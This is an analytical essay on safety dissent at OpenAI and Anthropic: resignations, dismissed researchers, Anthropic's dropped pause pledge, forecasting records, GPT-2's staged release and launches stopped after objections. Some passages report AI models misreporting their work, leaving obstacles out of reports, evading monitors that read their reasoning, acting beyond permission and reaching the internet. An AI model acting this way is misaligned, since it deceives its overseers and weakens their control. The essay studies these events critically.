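Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's complaint in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, and Fortune (2025) later noted that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership. The company had promised his team 20% of its computing power, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got it. If these reports are right, the leaders knew what Leike wanted and overruled him.

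OpenAI then dissolved the team. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety were still there in August. He thought those leaving were "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

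### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, on 3 October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He mainly blames the company's culture. According to a 凤凰网 article about the essay, he thinks Silicon Valley succeeded through extreme self-confidence, but dangerous technology requires a humility that Silicon Valley's culture lacks.

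Robinson argues that trial and error produces bigger failures as models become more capable. One of his examples is the model that reached the internet after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut such a model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Wallstreetcn reports that two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training.

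Robinson also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. Christiano wrote that rapid progress in AI could very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson argues that if Christiano is right, "the time for trial and error is over", because a lab whose mistake leads to such a loss of control may not get another try.

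He wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with layers of safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also wants researchers to find better ways of making models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

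Robinson blames recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Speed can make several safeguards fail at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three safeguards stand between a mistake and an accident, and each fails about 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together in about one case in 1,000. Now suppose staff are rushed in one case out of ten, and each safeguard fails half the time in those cases and 5% of the time otherwise. Each still fails just under 10% of the time overall, but all three fail together in about one case in 80. A lab could copy a nuclear plant's safeguards and get much less protection from them than the plant does if the lab's staff were often in a hurry.

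Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who does research at OpenAI, pointed out that the comparison with aviation is imperfect because aviation had time to learn its safety lessons from serious accidents, and AI does not. The lack of time makes Robinson's warning more urgent, but aviation's rules came partly from the trial and error he wants to end. Airlines also know what a crash is, whereas Robinson says that AI labs lack even a complete definition of alignment, the training of AI to respect human values. Formal reviews also did not stop NASA from launching Challenger.

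Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July after nearly nine years, agreed with Robinson's main criticism. He thought safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. The pseudonymous commentator roon called iterative deployment a huge success. Both could be right, since a method can work well until its failures become too large to accept.

OpenAI responded that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working with more outside testers and improving its live monitoring. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release only days before supports this, but OpenAI made that decision because its tests had found a fault. Robinson is more worried about faults that no test will find in time.

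Some readers online said he had spoken up only after making his money. That may be a reason to question his motives, but OpenAI itself had reported that its safeguards failed, so the evidence for the failure doesn't depend on his account.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Robinson chose to leave, but OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

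The researchers replied in posts on X and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The table gives the researchers' account.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which was investigating the break-in | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so this was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
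| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, and she reported the accidental click within minutes |

They also denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

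Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, but OpenAI's leaders publicly agreed with much of what the three wanted, which complicates this explanation. In their letter, the three ask the company to let outside auditors work inside it, as Altman had promised on 12 September. They also ask OpenAI to preserve monitorability, people's ability to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They quote Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, as calling this ability "fragile". In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

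But it is easy to agree with a principle. An employee who tries to turn it into a binding agreement with other companies, as Balesni was doing, may cause much more trouble. According to Korbak, OpenAI put nothing in writing when it fired him, which makes its explanation harder to check.

The letter also gives evidence in OpenAI's favour. "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly," the three wrote of the time before their dismissal, and they said the company encouraged staff to consult outside safety organisations. People who feel that a company has treated them unfairly have little reason to exaggerate how open it used to be, although the praise partly serves their interest by making the dismissals look like a sharper break with the past. A company can let its staff argue freely and still overrule them, as executives reportedly did with the two employees who asked for better monitoring.

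Two years earlier, however, Kokotajlo had told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Perhaps employees could speak freely inside OpenAI but had more trouble telling the public.

The dismissals could frighten staff even if OpenAI was right to make them. A researcher who knows that the company fired Korbak over his contact with METR, but not what he did wrong, would not know how to avoid the same mistake. Her safest choice would be to talk to METR less. She might still raise a problem with her own manager, but outside investigators would learn less from her, as the research on silence would predict.

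OpenAI could reduce this fear, without publishing personnel files, by telling staff exactly what they may share with outside evaluators and who can approve sharing anything else. The letter asks for such rules. Achiam accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret, but said the type of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such a damaging step was justified.

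The case also differs from OceanGate's dismissal of David Lochridge, who had just filed a report on the faults in a particular submersible. Neither side has said that Korbak, Wang or Balesni was trying to stop a particular launch.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became Anthropic's chief executive. The founders thought powerful AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted to build it at a company that put safety first.

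In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also argued that the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

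Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned that same month. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, so his letter is weak evidence about the policy.

Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, gave a more specific warning when he quit the industry in September. He feared that labs were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control, and thought that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

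The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a public statement on 18 November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different views probably had different reasons for signing, so the statement is better evidence that many people distrust Anthropic than that they agree on what it should do.

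The critics have a strong point about the pledge. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for dropping the promise. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change openly. If it no longer intended to keep the promise, leaving it in place would have misled anyone who relied on it.

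### Whether building AI to make it safe is contrarian

Anthropic's belief that careful people should build dangerous AI because others will build it anyway may have been contrarian in 2021, but leaders of several AI companies now say something similar. Among AI labs, the contrarians are now employees such as Coxon, who resigned because he rejected this belief, rather than executives who repeat it.

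The belief can still make a leader hard to persuade. If new tests show that AI is more dangerous than he thought, he can conclude that it is even more important for a careful company to build it first, and so treat the danger as a reason to continue. In Graham's terms, safe AI is Anthropic's goal and building the most advanced models is its method. Anthropic had promised to pause that work under a stated condition, which it has now removed.

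Each lab can also persuade itself that it is the careful one. Kokotajlo told Goldman it was unsurprising that AI companies decide it would be good for humanity if they won the race, since "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". This resembles the reference group neglect that Camerer and Lovallo found in their student subjects.

Anthropic's best reply is that its belief depends on facts about its rivals, not just on how dangerous AI is in general. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the other labs would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic stopped, and that Anthropic adds a 1% chance of its own by building AI. Building then makes the world safer if Anthropic's example, research and lobbying bring the rivals' risk below about 9%. If competition from Anthropic instead hurries the rivals and raises their risk to 11%, the total is about 12%, and Anthropic should have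 stayed out.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences its rivals for the better. NPR reports that OpenAI followed it in promising outside evaluators more access. Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan, according to Constantin. But these are mostly promises, and nobody has measured how much competition from Anthropic makes other labs hurry. Robinson's essay also mentions that Anthropic once turned off some of its own safeguards by accident.

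Anthropic could decide in advance what evidence would count against its belief, as the startups trained by Camuffo and colleagues did with theirs. For example, it might agree to reconsider if rivals repeatedly shortened their safety tests to keep up with its releases. Outsiders could then check whether it was following the evidence.

### How departures can make a workforce more confident

A lab's staff can become more confident on average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of a large lab's researchers worry that it is moving dangerously fast. Each year 40% of these worried researchers leave, compared with 10% of the others. The lab fills every vacancy, and 10% of recruits share the worry.

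| | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who are worried | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Chance that a random group of five includes a worried researcher | 67% | 52% | 40% | 30% |

If the chief executive surveyed his staff each year, he would see concern fall by almost two thirds and might think that the company's safety work had reassured people. He would be mistaking missing reports for good news, like a hospital director who praises the ward that reports the fewest errors. Most meetings of five people would also no longer include anyone who saw the danger differently.

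The worried researchers could be mistaken. Goldman notes that in 2024, prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the AI safety community was exaggerating the threat to humanity. If the worried researchers were wrong, the average opinion at the lab would become more accurate as they left, but the lab would still have fewer people to make the others explain themselves.

There is also evidence that many worried people have stayed. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which asks for development of the most advanced AI to slow down so that safety can catch up. NPR dates the petition to July 2026, two years after the departures Kokotajlo counted. OpenAI has also brought in worried people from outside, including Christiano, who now sits on the committee with the final say on its safety decisions. These examples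 count against the idea that only confident people remain, but they do not show whether worried people have been leaving faster than others.

Kokotajlo's figures cannot settle this either. If the number of safety staff fell from 30 to 16, 47% left, but many AI researchers change jobs for better pay or to start companies. Suppose each of the 30 was as likely to leave as OpenAI's other researchers. If 25% of the others left over the same months, the probability that 14 or more of the 30 would leave by chance is less than 1%. If 35% of the others left, the probability is about one in eight, so the departures would be only weak evidence of anything unusual. OpenAI has not published the departure rate for its other researchers, and the count of 30 is one former employee's estimate.

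Researchers would need to know what people believed before they left to show that departures were making a lab more confident. They could survey all staff anonymously each year about the risks of the lab's models, then compare how many of the worried and the unworried had left a year later, allowing for seniority, pay and type of work. They would also have to survey new recruits, since a lab could lose nobody and still become more confident by hiring people who see little danger. A record of who had formally objected to a launch would help to distinguish people who left because they were worried from those who left because nobody had listened.

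Public statements by former staff are a poor substitute for such data. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees stood to lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after her report. Some of those who left before then may have said nothing because they had no complaint, and others because they could not afford to lose their shares.

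## Doubters who were wrong about scaling and GPT-2

OpenAI's bet on larger language models is the strongest evidence for the founder ideal. Its researchers expected these models, which predict the next word of a text, to keep improving as OpenAI made them larger and trained them on more text. Many specialists wrongly doubted this. But the same researchers also warned in 2019 that their new model, GPT-2, might be too dangerous to release in full, and that warning proved too strong.

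### The bet on larger models

An older view of AI held that a machine could use language well only if people built the link between words and meanings into it. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) contrasts this view with a 2018 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said it worked much better to start with a system that had "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and let it learn.

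According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and learned from more than ten times as much data. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7% without any training for the task. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. OpenAI expected more computing power and data to bring further gains, and noted that others had published similar hypotheses.

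The doubters had evidence too. GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, and it was far worse than specialised systems at answering questions and summarising. Even on familiar subjects, it wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. One complaint was that the press should not be covering GPT-2 because it was nothing special.

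OpenAI's staff had evidence for scaling as well as conviction. In his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (2024), Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls that the team had trained a series of models, starting at about 120 million parameters, and had seen abilities jump as the models grew. They expected that they could build stronger models by enlarging GPT-2.

Being wrong would have cost them little. Clark cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train.

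OpenAI followed GPT-2 with the much larger GPT-3, and Clark traces ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to the same approach, with extra training to follow instructions. Critics who called GPT-2 nothing special were wrong, but those who said in 2019 that size alone would not be enough may have been partly right, because more recent progress has also come from other methods, such as giving a model more time to reason before it answers.

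### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

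| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
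| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most people about both tests. The last forecast, which was wrong by 28 years, comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of large language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

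An AI executive who ignored expert doubts about what his models could soon do would therefore have been right more often than the experts. This is better evidence than most founder success stories, because people recorded their forecasts in advance and Todd could count the misses on both sides.

Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo had helped write after leaving OpenAI. They found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. According to Todd, forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now were right.

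Experts underestimate some technologies and overestimate others. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. But the experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A founder who had learned from AI to ignore all technical pessimists would have badly overestimated carbon capture.

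### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Nolan reports that some critics dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. Clark now partly agrees, saying OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

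OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months, so it could study each one before deciding on the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
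| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step, from the 774-million-parameter version to the full model, added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. In August, OpenAI had also named evidence that could change its plans, either misuse of the 774-million version or a finding by one of its research partners. It did not say how much misuse would be enough.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. Staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 to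 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But OpenAI found no direct misuse, and it released the full model in November.

This monitoring could easily have missed something. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and skilled criminals are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI also withheld the largest version for most of that time, so nine months of monitoring could not show what would have happened if it had released everything in February.

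Events after the full release are better evidence. Clark wrote in 2024 that every misuse on OpenAI's list had since occurred, but mostly much later and with much better systems. He thought the effects had so far been less serious than OpenAI expected.

OpenAI also misjudged which kinds of misuse would be common. By the time it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. Many were misusing it in ways OpenAI had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's output because it worried about long misleading articles, but a pilot study later suggested that the limits did little to prevent violations of its rules.

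### Whether the caution was a mistake

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI said its "outsized caution" with GPT-2 made sense when it expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. But Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release, wrote that none of the caution depended on a sudden jump, and that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons along the way was an early form of iterative deployment. He was defending his own work, but the 2019 announcement supports him. In it, OpenAI cited the risks of spam, fake news and impersonation, which do not require a sudden jump to AGI.

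Other researchers continued to see value in staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains that OpenAI hoped it would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The paper recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release, and suggests that a neutral board could choose who gets early access, so that auditors would have less reason to fear losing it if they published unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommend staged release, but that it fails if the model leaks. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering limited access.

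The delay had drawbacks. Programmers and writers who were already using the smaller versions to complete code and correct grammar had to wait for a better one. Clark also suspects that holding GPT-2 back made others more eager to copy it. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could, so OpenAI's delay gave less than nine months of protection.

Still, heeding a warning can be the right decision even if the warning turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing GPT-2 at once would have gained 1 if the fear of serious misuse was unfounded and lost 30 if it was justified. By the rule worked out earlier, OpenAI should have waited if it thought the chance of serious misuse was above about 3%. If other people's copies would have caused half of the harm anyway, the threshold rises to about 6%. Someone who put the risk at 10% in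 February 2019 would have been right to wait in both cases, although nine out of ten such delays would turn out to be unnecessary.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns against concluding only that OpenAI looked silly, without understanding exactly why its decision was a mistake. One false alarm should barely change how a leader treats the next warning. In the earlier example of 2,000 launches, eight of nine warnings were wrong, but the leader still had good reason to heed each one.

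### What being right about capability shows

Many academic researchers failed to see how important GPT-2 was, but they were mostly right that OpenAI had little need to withhold it. OpenAI's staff understood what larger models would become but overestimated the danger of this one. Evidently, people could judge well what a system would be able to do and still misjudge how it would be used.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a related question with more people, using a forecasting tournament in which 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by the time of its analysis. It compared participants' accuracy on those questions with how likely they thought various threats were to wipe out humanity, or come close, by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried.

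The comparison weakens a founder's argument that the long-term risks must be low because he was right about scaling, since people with equally good records disagree with him. It cannot show who is right about those risks, because nobody can score forecasts about them yet. Many of the 38 questions were about other subjects, such as energy and weapons.

Capability forecasts do matter to safety in one way, because anyone who underestimates what models can do will also tend to underestimate the dangers that depend on those abilities. For example, a model must be able to find flaws in software before it can use them to break into a company. Todd's results are therefore a reason to be suspicious of anyone who dismisses a warning by saying that today's models are too weak to carry out the threat.

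### Confidence after success

Being right can also make a person's later judgement worse. *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?* (Hilary and Menzly, 2006) studied financial analysts who predict companies' earnings. Analysts who had been more accurate than the median over the previous four quarters tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus in their next forecast. Hilary and Menzly think these analysts had taken too much credit for a short run of success.

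Luck can easily produce such a run. If beating the median were a coin toss each quarter, one analyst in 16 would do it four times in a row. The end of a lucky run might explain some of the lost accuracy, but not why the analysts also moved away from what everyone else thought.

Gilles Hilary and Charles Hsu found a similar result for managers forecasting their own firms' earnings, according to a 2012 article from HKUST's business school in Hong Kong. After a series of accurate forecasts, managers were more likely to issue a less accurate one. Hilary and Hsu think that success leads managers to rely too much on private information and too little on public signals. Suppose public signals point to earnings of $1.00 a share, a manager's private information points to $1.20, and the two deserve equal weight. He should forecast $1.10. If he gives his own information 80% of the weight after a run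 of successes, he forecasts $1.16. When the company then earns $1.09, his forecast is off by seven cents instead of one.

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, Billett and Qian (2008) tracked individual chief executives' acquisitions and measured how investors reacted to each announcement. On average, the first deals had no effect on shareholders' wealth, but later ones reduced it. Executives whose earlier acquisitions had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their earlier success did not reduce the losses. According to Newswise, the researchers think these executives sincerely believed they were helping shareholders.

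Billett and Qian's result has other possible explanations. An executive may buy the most suitable company first, leaving only worse choices, and investors' first reaction to a deal may be mistaken. The two studies of earnings forecasts are more convincing because the actual earnings show who was wrong. None of this research measured AI founders or safety decisions. But analysts still seem to learn too much from success even though they get a clear result every quarter. A founder who won one enormous bet on scaling may wait years for evidence about his judgement of safety.

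### Believers in scaling who worried about safety

Several of OpenAI's safety staff had helped to prove that larger models worked. A founder might reasonably have distrusted them if they had instead said that larger models would not work. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, Brundage and Ilya Sutskever all helped write the GPT-2 announcement. The Amodeis and Clark were among those who left to found Anthropic, Sutskever later co-led the Superalignment team, and Brundage became a public critic of the company.

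Someone who expects models to keep gaining abilities has more reason to worry about what those models will do than someone who expects progress to stall. Kokotajlo, for example, expected faster progress than occurred and is among OpenAI's best-known safety critics.

Other critics doubt both the technology's promise and its safety. Marcus, who had dismissed Schmidt's forecast, told Nolan that OpenAI was pursuing a technology that "probably can't ever be properly aligned". His mistake about mathematics is a reason to discount his forecasts of AI's capabilities, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can make AI safe.

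People who believed in scaling and worried about its dangers also disagree about what to do. Clark concluded from GPT-2 that he and his colleagues were bad at predicting when harms would arrive and how serious they would be. By 2024 he was wary of strict measures that depend on one confident forecast, such as requiring a licence to develop AI. He still favoured the GPT-2 announcement's proposal that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

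## Objections that stopped a launch, and rules that give them force

Most of the objectors described so far lost. In 2026, however, OpenAI did not go ahead as intended with two plans that its own staff or advisers had resisted: letting ChatGPT hold erotic conversations and releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The objections may have changed the outcome in both cases, but the evidence is much better for Astra.

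### The adult mode OpenAI kept postponing

OpenAI banned sexually explicit output in late 2021, about a year before it released ChatGPT. It later planned an "adult mode" in ChatGPT for users who were old enough, and Altman defended the plan as treating "adult users like adults".

In January 2026, OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI unanimously opposed the company's plan for an X-rated chatbot, according to da Costa's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*. The council's members, who have backgrounds in psychology, warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. One member mentioned ChatGPT users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with it.

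Data supported the worry about children. OpenAI's age-estimation software at first misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million of them could have reached the explicit material. Many would never have looked for it, but even a 1% error rate would have given about a million minors access.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, had also opposed adult mode and told colleagues that the safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. OpenAI dismissed her in early January after allegations that she denies. The company says her dismissal had nothing to do with her safety concerns. Da Costa finds the timing suspicious but gives no other evidence of a link. The account is a short summary that leans towards the critics.

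OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult content option in February and said it still meant to offer it. By September, the option had no launch date and ChatGPT still refused erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council may deserve some of the credit, but OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It had made reliable age checks a condition of the launch, and the early checks were poor. Altman had also told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company had closed its video app, Sora, and could easily have seen an erotic chatbot as another side quest.

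### Why GPT-6.1 Astra never came out

News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press reported on 28 September 2026 that the company was delaying the release (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Wall Street Journal, which had the story first, reported that OpenAI had scrapped it (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

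OpenAI cancelled this version, which it had planned to launch in October, but said it would build later versions on the same base model. It published the successor's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a better model.

According to Zeff, researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

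These researchers had poor scores on alignment tests to support their objections, an advantage the people who tested GPT-4o in 2025 lacked. The cancellation is good evidence that poor test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company will keep its promise to block launches on qualitative signals.

None of these reports names the person or committee that made the decision. Jain explained the decision in public, but she may have made it, recommended it or only announced it. We also don't know whether anyone senior argued for launching, so we cannot tell whether the researchers won an argument or their managers already agreed with them.

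OpenAI was under unusual pressure that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model that OpenAI had found deceptive in its own tests would have been hard to defend.

But cancelling also had drawbacks. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but he thinks that explanation is weak, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

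GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes it harder to tell how strict OpenAI's standard for launching a model is. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new model's system card. OpenAI reports there that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Leaving out obstacles resembles the dishonesty that was one reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found the new fault milder or easier to contain, but outsiders would need to see the pass mark and GPT-6.1's scores to check.

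### Whether the staff petition mattered

Two months before the cancellation, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI does the work of improving AI. They do not ask any company to pause or to hold back a model, so the petition's wording is milder than some accounts suggest.

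The break-in at Hugging Face prompted AI staff to petition the US for a way to pace AI, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatures on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171.

There is no direct evidence that the petition affected OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The petition predates the decision and mentions no launch, and reports of the cancellation do not connect the two. The signers also argue that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone, yet OpenAI then did so with this model.

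The petition may have had an indirect influence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, both signed it, so a researcher with a worrying test result knew that two powerful people had publicly accepted the case for being able to slow down. But with such senior signatories, the petition was hardly dissent. Anthropic's chief executive also signed it, and both companies endorsed it from their official accounts.

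### What different rules let an objector do

Objections from the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra stopped its launch, but a future team with the same evidence might face a less receptive executive. Companies and governments have tried several rules that make an objection harder to set aside.

| Rule | What an objector can do | Who can overrule her |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without a veto | Put her case to the people deciding | Whoever controls the launch |
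| Approval committee | Persuade its members to refuse | Higher management or the board, depending on the company |
| Limit fixed in advance | Show that a result has crossed the limit | Whoever can change the limit or accept the safeguards |
| Outside evaluators | Give her evidence to people the company does not employ | The company, unless a law or contract stops it |
| Whistleblower law | Report a danger, with a legal claim if the company punishes her | A court can reject her claim, and the company can still launch |

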